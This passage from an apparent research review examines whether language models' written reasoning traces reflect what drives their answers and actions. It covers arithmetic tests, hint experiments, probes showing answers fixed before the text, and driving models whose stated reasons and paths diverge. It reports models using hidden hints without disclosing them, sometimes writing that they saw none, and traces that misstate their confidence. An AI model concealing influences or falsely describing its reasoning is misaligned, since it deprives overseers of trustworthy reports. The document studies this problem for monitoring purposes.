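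Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tentatively concludes that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, considers complete faithfulness in every situation a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. Someone checking for a dangerous plan can learn a lot from a text that mentions the plan but omits most of the calculation. But an auditor who wants to know whether a driving model reacted to a cyclist needs the text to include that particular cause.

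### The trace as an external store

METR suggests treating a trace as a tool that helps a model with memory and planning, not as a story about its reasoning. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea by comparing a language model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to contain whatever the person will need next, but it doesn't have to explain anything to a visitor, and the person may use private abbreviations.

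A language model has to carry over only the text, including the original question, from one word to the next. Models store some internal results to save time, but they could recalculate these from the text.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between storing and explaining with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the results:

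(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

A program that writes only the sequence needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth. If someone changed the 14 to 15, the program would produce 44. The answer depends on the text, but the text does not show the rule. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took these numbers literally would misunderstand the sequence, though the program could still get the right answer.

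The example also shows a limit of intervention experiments. If changing the text changes the result, in mathematics or in driving, then the model used the text. But it may not have used the words in their ordinary sense, and the text may not describe the calculation between one step and the next.

Private codes may be uncommon in practice. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language could lead models to use words with their usual meanings, because an elaborate code would take extra computation and would differ from their training text. If so, a trace could both store a model's intermediate work and partly explain it in readable terms. They doubt that a trace can always do both well, since the notes most useful to the model may not be the clearest to a person.

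Even ordinary words may not show which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models from successive points in their solutions, 50 times at each point, and measured how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem wrongly, and this probability did not change. Later it wrote that it might have misplaced a point, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent because this check exposed a wrong sign. The two remarks look equally important in the text. Language models that judged the importance of steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed.

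## Does the mathematical answer depend on the written steps?

Since a reader cannot tell from a solution which steps the model used, researchers change the solution or the question and check whether the answer changes too. A small problem is enough to explain the usual tests. A farm fills 15 boxes with 12 eggs each and has 7 eggs left over. Then 9 eggs break. How many whole eggs remain? A model writes:

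15 × 12 = 180

180 + 7 = 187

187 − 9 = 178

### Five tests on three lines of arithmetic

In a truncation test, the tester cuts the solution after the first line and makes the model answer immediately. If the model answers 178, it did not need to write the other two lines. It may still have used those lines in the full solution, just as someone who can add in their head may read a sum off the page. If the model answers 180, it probably needed the later lines.

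The tester can also insert a mistake, such as changing 180 to 190. Following the altered line gives 197 and then 188, so an answer of 188 is good evidence that the model used the written number. An answer of 178 is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or corrected the error by going back to the question.

In a filler test, a row of dots replaces all three lines. The dots contain no results, but they let the model do some extra calculation before it answers. If the model still answers 178, it needed neither the words nor the numbers. If it fails, the content probably mattered, though the unfamiliar dots may also have caused the error.

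Rewording a step, for example as "fifteen dozen eggs make 180", changes its expression but keeps its content. If the model then gave a different answer, that would suggest the original wording carried information a reader could not see, like the private codes that Levy and colleagues imagine. An unchanged answer is evidence against such a code, but a model that ignored the text entirely would also give the same answer.

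The last test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is 168. If the model switches to 168 and its text never mentions the professor, the text omits a cause of the answer. The written steps may still have contributed, as Zaman and Srivastava found when they replaced such texts with dots. If the model keeps its answer of 178, we learn nothing about the text from the test.

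Only the hint test checks whether the text discloses what influenced the answer. The other four check whether the answer depends on the text, so a model can do well on them and badly on the hint test.

Even tests with the same purpose often disagree. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with labels marking each solution as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows how well each test agreed with the labels on AQuA, the algebra dataset that Ling and colleagues built. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

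| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistakes | 54.0 | 10.7 | 42.1 | 29.9 |
| Removed steps | 28.0 | 9.0 | 40.8 | −2.6 |
| Truncation | 33.7 | 8.5 | −5.4 | 13.4 |
| Rewording | 21.1 | 2.4 | 35.6 | 1.5 |

Inserting mistakes worked best for all four models, but for Qwen2.5 it was barely better than chance. The labels could also be at fault, because they rest on people's judgement, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

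### Early results, inside and outside mathematics

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, truncated written solutions, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with filler on a range of multiple-choice tasks. How much the answer depended on the text varied considerably between tasks. The dependence was strongest, by some margin, in AQuA and in LogiQA, a set of logic questions. The other tasks mostly tested general knowledge and common sense.

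The researchers suggest that the model may have relied on its text in these tasks because it could not do them well otherwise, or because logical problems may make it clearer that the answer should follow from the steps. Their results for models of different sizes favour the first reason, because dependence on the text varied with the model even when the task stayed the same. Dependence was also a poor guide to how much the text improved accuracy, since a model can follow its own steps to a wrong answer.

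In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent, and the explanations never mentioned the position of the answers. The tasks were general reasoning puzzles and questions about social stereotypes, not mathematics.

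The two studies are therefore compatible. Any written justification of a wrong answer to the egg problem would also have to contain at least one false line, which a reader could find. Reliance on a hint that gives away the right answer is harder to detect, because the model can still write a correct derivation of that answer.

### Reasoning models that use hints silently

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to models trained to write long reasoning traces. The disclosure rates that Barez and colleagues cite for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 come from this study and cover only cases where the hint influenced the answer.

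The rate depends heavily on the hint and on what counts as disclosure. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, placed a black square beside the correct option in a series of easy examples, then beside a possibly wrong option in the real question. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the square in 25 per cent of the cases where it switched to the marked option. The rate was 17 per cent for a Qwen reasoning model and 35 per cent for a Gemini one. Among models without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3 per cent.

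*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment by Chen and colleagues and found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, up from 39 per cent in the original. The paper attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. With rates of 25, 39 and 74.8 per cent for one model, a single rate of honesty about hints is not very meaningful. But all three experiments found many cases where the model did not disclose a hint's influence.

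*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used hints in the question but wrote that they saw none. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful, but this defence does not cover a false denial.

These experiments show that a model trained to reason at length can still leave out things that influenced its answer. They mostly used general knowledge and science questions, so they don't show how often this happens in mathematics.

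### Valid solutions with different scores

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) introduces a measure for cases where the text looks entirely correct. It compares the earlier steps that influence each new step with those the new step logically needs. To identify the needed steps, a separate language model reads the solution and lists, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. In the egg problem, the third line needs only the second.

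The researchers then calculate how well the model being tested predicts each step when it has all the earlier steps, only the necessary ones, or none. They compare these predictions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D₁ = divergence between predictions with all earlier steps and with only the necessary ones

D₂ = divergence between predictions with the necessary steps and with none

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

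A score of zero means that all the influence of the earlier text comes from the necessary steps. A score near one means that almost all of it comes from steps the new line does not logically need. The researchers calculate the score for the final answer alone and for the whole solution.

One example comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems. It asks for the area of the region defined by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. Qwen3-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, solved it in four steps:

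x² + 8x + y² − 2y − 8 = 0

(x + 4)² + (y − 1)² = 25

r = 5

area = 25π

Each step needs only the one before it. For the third step, D₁ was 3.77 and D₂ was 25.0, so the score was 3.77 / (3.77 + 25.0), or about 0.13. The researchers then had the model solve the problem again with private information in the prompt, and told it to use the information if helpful but not to reveal it.

| Private information | Score for the answer | Score for the whole solution |
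|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.000001 | 0.047 |
| An expert says the answer is 25π | 0.125 | 0.172 |
| An expert says the answer is not 25π | 0.010 | 0.175 |
| An outline of the solution | 0.008 | 0.215 |

All four solutions are valid, reach 25π and have the same logical structure. They differ only slightly, in wording and layout.

The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the model used more hidden information. Without the hint, D₁ for the answer was about a millionth and D₂ was 4.17. If the hint is present in all the comparisons, as the definition implies, the model can predict 25π without any steps, so D₂ shrinks and the ratio can rise even if D₁ remains tiny. The rise would then mean that the answer depended less on the written steps, but it would not locate a hidden calculation.

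The score also reflects style, because a line may copy notation from an earlier step that it doesn't logically need, and the measure counts this as unfaithfulness. This may explain part of the average score of 17.65 per cent for whole solutions to MATH problems without a hint.

Endorsing the model's original answer raised the average score for the answer from 3.14 to 5.01 per cent over many MATH problems, and from 2.93 to 6.21 per cent on Omni-MATH-2, a harder collection. It did not raise the scores for whole solutions, but the outline raised them from 17.65 to 18.92 per cent on MATH and from 19.69 to 20.51 per cent on Omni-MATH-2.

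These increases show that the measure responds to hidden hints in roughly the expected places. They cannot show how often models conceal influences without being told to, because the researchers told the model to conceal them and ran the mathematical tests with hints only on Qwen3-30B. The scores also had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct.

### Settling on an answer before the text ends

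Repeated truncation can show when a model settles on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and forced an answer each time. They recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in that answer after sentence i and looked for the largest increase:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The researchers call the sentence with the largest increase in confidence the commitment boundary. If confidence were 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.93 after four successive sentences, the boundary would be the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.65. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly.

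The data included mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), as well as logic puzzles and science questions. Gpt-oss-20b reached the boundary after 43 to 68 per cent of its text, depending on the dataset, and Google's gemma-4-26B after 13 to 23 per cent. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

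To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to five. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same proportion after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the model used the earlier text. The contrast with the later text is harder to interpret, because when the researchers altered the earlier part they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later lines from which to recover. The later text also had some effect, since altering it changed 28 per cent of the answers. Scalena and colleagues caution that they measured only the answer a model gives when forced to stop, and that later text may have other uses.

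They also found evidence of real searching before the boundary. In many MATH-500 traces, gpt-oss-20b had high confidence in one answer and later switched to another. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace. One used a probe, a small program trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity, and the other used a second language model that read only the text. If the probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the text does not show how settled the answer already is. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

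They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which mainly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Neither is a mathematics benchmark. They compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed over the trace. A difference near zero means that the text and the internal answer develop together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text lagged behind its internal answer even on the harder questions.

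One example was a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90 per cent confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

The pattern is widespread. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that, across nine models and seven benchmarks, internal commitment to an answer coincided with the answer appearing in the text on only 61.9 per cent of steps. The pattern also occurs in agents. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model moving through a grid typically settled on its next move about halfway through its reasoning.

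### When the problem is too hard without writing

These results support the general rule that a model's answer depends more on its written steps when it cannot solve the problem without them. The difference between recall and graduate science in DeepSeek-R1 fits this rule, as does the importance of the written steps in AQuA in 2023. The results of Cox and colleagues also fit. They predicted answers before the reasoning began, and their predictions were least accurate in the task where reasoning helped most.

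The same problem can be hard for one model and easy for another. Boppana and colleagues also examined smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's accuracy for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The full model, with 671 billion parameters, had usually settled on its answer almost immediately. As models improve, they should need written steps for fewer of the problems in any fixed benchmark.

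Du and colleagues counted a step in a mathematical solution as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Almost every solution that the Qwen3 models they used wrote for an AIME problem contained at least one such step. The proportion was lower for MATH-500 and for GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

Their test differs from truncation because the model continues writing after each cut. If a tester removed "15 × 12 = 180" from the egg problem, the model would probably write it again and still reach 178. The line would then count as inconsequential even if the model needed to write it. Du and colleagues also found that the share of solutions with a high chance of success from the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent when Qwen3-1.7B used its long reasoning mode. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the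 response begins", but the model still wrote out its reasoning in each new attempt. The result is evidence that the model solved these problems reliably, but not that it could have solved them without writing.

Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. This apparent conflict with the rule may arise because they excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without any reasoning. That removed the easiest problems, where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text. Among the remaining problems, differences between models may matter more, since some may continue checking for longer than others.

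### What an unchanged answer leaves open

Text can be unnecessary without being false. After reaching 178, a model might check its multiplication by writing 180 ÷ 12 = 15. Deleting this line would not change the answer, but the line is true. If the check had failed, the model might have changed its answer. When Liu and colleagues removed every step that did not lead logically to the answer, accuracy on the two mathematical datasets changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The removed steps were redundant, which makes the solutions long-winded but does not show that they are dishonest.

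Expressions of doubt are harder to judge. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realizations and changes of direction were about twice as frequent in traces where the probe was not confident throughout (0.045 per step) as in traces where it was (0.020). This suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. But if a model's answer is already fixed when it writes that it needs to recall a term, it misrepresents its confidence, even if everything it writes about the term is correct.

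Inserted mistakes raise a similar problem. Suppose 15 × 12 is changed to equal 190 in the written steps, and the model still answers 178. If the model first writes that 15 × 12 is actually 180, the text records the correction. If it goes straight from 190 to 178, the text omits the correction, as in the triangle example from Barez and colleagues. A test that records only the final answer treats these cases alike, and may wrongly count the written correction as evidence that the text doesn't matter.

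A more decisive experiment would combine several tests on the same model and problems. Researchers would first measure how often the model solves the problems without writing out steps. They would then alter an intermediate result and check whether the answer changes to the value that follows from the alteration, such as 188, since any other change could just mean that the alteration confused the model. They would also record whether the model openly corrects the alteration. Finally, they would change the same quantity inside the network while leaving the text alone, to see whether the answer matches the text or the internal value when the two conflict.

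The final step, changing a model's internal activity to produce a predicted answer, is the hardest. Dalton (2026) tried this with carried digits in addition in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton could read the carry from the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model, but changing it produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5 per cent of 64 cases. Until such changes work reliably, researchers can show that a model used its written steps, but they cannot rule out that it also calculated the answer by another route.

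## Does the action follow from the stated reason?

If a driving model writes "slow down for the cyclist ahead" and the car slows down, the sentence can still mislead in two ways. There may be no cyclist, so the reason is not grounded in the scene. Or there may be a cyclist, but the car would have slowed down whatever the model wrote, so the action does not depend on the stated reason.

A stated reason can be false and still produce the action. Suppose a model mistakes a signpost for a cyclist, writes that there is a cyclist, and brakes for that reason. An engineer who read the explanation would quickly find the mistake.

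Researchers can test whether an action depends on the stated reason by changing the text and checking whether the action changes, as in the mathematical experiments. The test for grounding instead changes the images and checks the text. In driving, almost any edit to the text moves the planned path a little, so researchers have to decide how large a change counts as evidence of dependence.

### Explanations without an image

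*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests whether models' answers about driving scenes depend on the images. The researchers gave 12 models, most of them general-purpose, 20,498 questions with reference answers. They used 17 settings: clean images, no images, and 15 kinds of image degradation, such as fog, water on the lens or a failed camera.

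Without an image, the models often scored about as well as they did with a clean one. They wrote plausible answers based on general knowledge or cues in the question. They could often recognize that an image was damaged, but mentioned it only when asked.

The usual scoring does not reveal this problem. DriveBench draws on an earlier dataset, DriveLM, where "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next move. A model can learn to give that answer without using the images. When Xie and colleagues removed all visual information from the input of a model trained on DriveLM, it still correctly answered over 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about other road users' movements. They found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, where most of the actions are stopping or driving forward. They chose a more balanced set of scenes for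 DriveBench, but scores based on word overlap or on a language model's overall rating still rewarded invented answers.

These results show that a good score for a driving explanation is weak evidence that the model used the image. They don't show how often models ignore images from working cameras, and most of the models tested do not plan a path.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 explanations that Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA, gave in normal operation in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They counted an explanation as reliable if it was accurate about the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. One hundred passed, and 43 of the 50 that failed made a claim that the images did not support, such as placing a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane.

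Explanations that mentioned keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those that mentioned changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates are not estimates of how often the model is wrong on an ordinary drive. Still, its explanations seem least reliable for manoeuvres that require it to judge gaps and the layout of lanes, which is where a passenger may most want them.

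### Training with and without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) used training to test whether a model's planned path depends on its reasoning. They built a dataset of about 50,000 moments from recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each moment, given the facts of the scene and the path the human driver then took. The researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data. Some versions wrote reasoning before the path, some received no camera images, and some received no "priors", the researchers' term for text giving the car's speed, recent movement and navigation goal.

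Each version received two scores out of 100. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, while the closed-loop score comes from letting the model control a simulated car. The table gives results for plans covering three seconds.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error in the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and priors | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
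| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Reasoning and images | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

The version without reasoning or images did as well as the full version, even in scenarios the researchers classed as hard, such as turns and lane changes. Song and colleagues hypothesize that these models plan mainly from the priors, and that the reasoning is a by-product of training that has little effect on the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

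The drop in the last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a snapshot from the cameras does not show how fast the car is moving, and any driver would plan badly without knowing that. The equal scores in the first three rows are better evidence, but they also reveal a weakness in the test. If a model can match a human driver for three seconds without seeing the road, most of these scenes do not require reasoning about the road. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores partly reflect the limits of current benchmarks.

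Their other tests examine a trained model directly. In one, they replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores barely changed, at 92.39 and 92.17, but the open-loop score is coarse. Its distance checks have a limit of 8 metres, so a plan can pass with an average error of several metres. The edit could therefore have moved many paths noticeably without affecting the score.

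In a more convincing test, the researchers changed the priors but not the images. They added a false sideways drift, equal to a tenth of the car's speed, to the velocity in the prompt. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the drift alone would have carried the car. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model's text still supported the correct direction, but its planned path went the other way.

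Song and colleagues also tried rewarding a model for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users in the scene. Its text came to mention more than 70 per cent of them on average, but the false drift still moved the path by 5.77 metres. The reward made the text better grounded but did not make the path depend on it.

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing differently trained models shows whether learning to write reasons improves planning, not whether one model's path depends on what it wrote. The results with swapped decisions partly address this objection, but only as measured by the coarse scores. Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from models that Song and colleagues trained themselves, so the hypothesis may not apply to systems that connect text and path differently.

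### Five edits to the reason

Manalu and colleagues worked with AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models. For each scene, they recorded the path that followed the model's own reasoning. They then edited the text, kept the images and everything else the same, and had the model plan again. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Deletion.** The model receives no reasoning text.
- **Filler.** Meaningless dots of the same length replace the text.
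- **Rewriting.** A language model changes the decision, for example from "nudge right" for a truck on the left to "nudge left" for a truck on the right.
- **Negation.** A fixed sentence contradicts the decision. "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" becomes a statement that the path is clear.
- **Swapping.** A decision from another scene replaces the original.

A model may react to unfamiliar wording even when the meaning stays the same. To allow for this, the researchers also had the model plan from a paraphrase of its reasoning, and subtracted the movement this caused:

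effect = D(edited path, original path) − D(paraphrased path, original path)

Here D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. If an edit moves the path by 1 metre and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the edit is 0.7 metres.

Blanking the cameras provided a baseline for judging whether an effect was large. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, averaged over 349 driving events. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the extra movement from rewriting the decision was about 19.5 per cent of the movement from blanking the cameras.

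The table gives all the effects in metres. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are the two sets of test scenes.

| Model and scenes | Deletion | Filler | Swapping | Rewriting | Negation | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
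| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Averaged over both models, deletion and filler had 15.65 per cent of the effect of blank cameras, while the three edits to the meaning had 3.26 per cent. Changing the meaning of ORION's decision moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did, so the new meaning had no detectable effect.

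Part of this difference may come from how much text each edit changed. In AutoVLA and ORION, the edits to the meaning altered only the passage that justifies the action. ORION recommended an action before that passage, so it could still have used the recommendation. The two Alpamayo models write only a sentence or so, and the edits covered the whole explanation. ORION also wouldn't normally produce an empty explanation, so it may have reacted to the deletion because the input was unfamiliar rather than because it needed the reasons.

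Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its explanation barely affected the path it planned, but all three changes to the explanation's meaning did affect it. The model apparently doesn't need the explanation to plan its usual path, but a wrong explanation can change that path. The small language models that Cox and colleagues studied behaved similarly.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is often weak, but this depends partly on their decision to compare the effect of editing the reasoning with the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and every obstacle at once, whereas changing a nudge from right to left should move a car by only a metre or two. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the reasoning moved the end of the path by 2.09 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is more than half the width of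 a typical lane. It would be fairer to compare this shift with the movement needed to follow the new sentence. The reported distances also don't show whether the path moved in the direction given in the edited text.

### Removing the object in the explanation

Manalu and colleagues tested grounding in the same models, except ORION, by removing the object that the explanation mentioned. For example, if Alpamayo 1.5's explanation for moving right was a stopped truck, they erased the truck from every camera image, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's explanations, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's.

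The new explanations did not describe the removed objects as still present. This is encouraging evidence of grounding, and it contrasts with DriveBench, where models often answered well with no image. The two results are compatible, because a model can use the objects in an image and still produce a plausible answer without one. The removal test also can't detect the kind of error Yu and colleagues found, in which a model identifies a real vehicle but puts it in the wrong lane.

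The paths did not always match the new explanations. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's first explanation was that the car was nudging right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, the explanation was that the car was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

### Stated direction and actual direction

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited explanations with the paths that accompanied them. For every scene where the text stated a move to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

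| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (92.6%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89.2%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (48.8%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (45.8%) | 0.01 m |

On this measure, Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction predicts its path no better than chance. But the measure doesn't account for bends in the road. The Alpamayo explanations the researchers quote mostly describe small nudges within a lane, and a bend can easily move a car further sideways than a nudge does.

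On a gentle bend, a car's sideways movement is roughly L² / (2R), where L is the distance travelled and R is the bend's radius. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans. If the road bends right with a radius of 500 metres, the car ends up 64² / 1000, or about 4.1 metres, to the right of its original heading. If it also nudges left by 1.5 metres, it still ends up 2.6 metres to the right, and the comparison counts this as a contradiction.

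In a case that Yu and colleagues found, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The lane curved right, and the car's path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, which matches the explanation.

Bends are unlikely to explain the whole result. They would push agreement towards 50 per cent, but nudges on straight roads should keep it somewhat above that. Some cars may have passed the obstacle and returned to the middle of the lane before the path ended. A car already angled to the left when the plan began would also finish to the right of its initial heading as it straightened out. In other cases, the path may have contradicted the text. Measuring the car's position relative to the lane throughout the manoeuvre would distinguish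 these possibilities.

The human judgements that Yu and colleagues collected suggest a smaller mismatch. These judgements cover only the 100 reliable explanations and take the road into account. In 74 cases, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. This figure isn't directly comparable with 71 of 155, because it includes decisions about speed and leaves out unreliable explanations. Even so, 26 paths did not match a sensible, well-grounded explanation. Seven of these were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

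AutoVLA's text and path may agree because both depend on the navigation instruction it receives. An instruction to turn left could lead it both to write "left" and to steer left, even if neither the text nor the path affected the other. This would explain why AutoVLA matches its stated direction in more than nine out of ten DriveLM scenes, yet reacts so little when someone changes the meaning of its text.

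*VLADriveBench* (2026) tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in a simulator and found the same contrast. ORION's text agreed well with its actions but had no real effect on them, whereas Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less well but did affect what the car did. Manalu and colleagues' figures for these two models fit this pattern, though they describe the effect in Alpamayo 1.5 as weak.

Yu and colleagues describe a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj that disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensors. When the disturbance changed the model's explanation, the model's path moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. Here too, the changed explanation may have moved the path, but a large disturbance could also have changed both. *Commit2Drive* (2026) says audits so far have found that driving models' reasoning is often ungrounded or only weakly connected to the path.

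In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the training methods that predicted paths most accurately were also among the most likely to produce justifications that did not fit the action. The study's Pinocchio critic is meant to reduce this mismatch.

### Deciding whether to speak

Agents that work entirely in text give stronger evidence that reasons can contribute to actions. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. It should speak in about 13 per cent of the cases in the data, for example when the group has accepted a wrong fact.

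The model was Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning. The main measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent. The original model scored 0.536 with reasoning and 0.096 without it, when it spoke at almost every opportunity. A version trained to decide immediately, with no reasoning to inspect, scored highest, at 0.620. It missed 7.9 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9 per cent for the reasoning model.

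Mendi and Bent describe this as a trade-off between performance and the ability to audit a decision. The comparison is slightly uneven because they had trained the faster model for this task but not the original reasoning model. However, further training of the reasoning model did not close the gap.

To find out when the model decided, they trained probes on its internal activity, as Boppana and colleagues did. Before the reasoning began, the probes scored 0.664 (0.5 is guessing), little better than the 0.631 scored by a program that used only the words of the conversation. The probes' score stayed near that level for three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In the version trained to decide immediately, the probes scored 0.997 before it had written anything. So the reasoning model did not seem to be justifying a decision it had already made, though the probes found a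 modest early signal in full-length conversations.

Mendi and Bent then edited the reasoning. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7 per cent of the decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3 per cent, mostly from silence to speaking. Disturbing the usual format evidently pushed the model back towards its habit of speaking at every opportunity, so the 27.7 per cent may overstate how many decisions depended on the missing half. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is better evidence about content, because it measures how much the first half of the real reasoning helped to preserve the original decision. Mendi and Bent call this effect modest but reliable.

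Even this result concerns the reasoning as a whole, not the particular reason it contains. The researchers also sorted the stated reasons into five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, and compared them with the type of help each conversation was written to require. For the original reasoning model, the types matched in 37.8 per cent of cases. Two people who sorted a sample of the reasons agreed only 38.3 per cent of the time, so the categories are too vague to show whether the model gave the right reason.

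### Reasoning from a different situation

Okcu and colleagues found a much larger effect of text in gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They gave the model one position on the grid, followed by reasoning it had written for another position, where it had chosen a different move, and made it choose immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the inserted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move for the position it was given. The action therefore depended on the reasoning even when the reasoning was not grounded in the model's current position.

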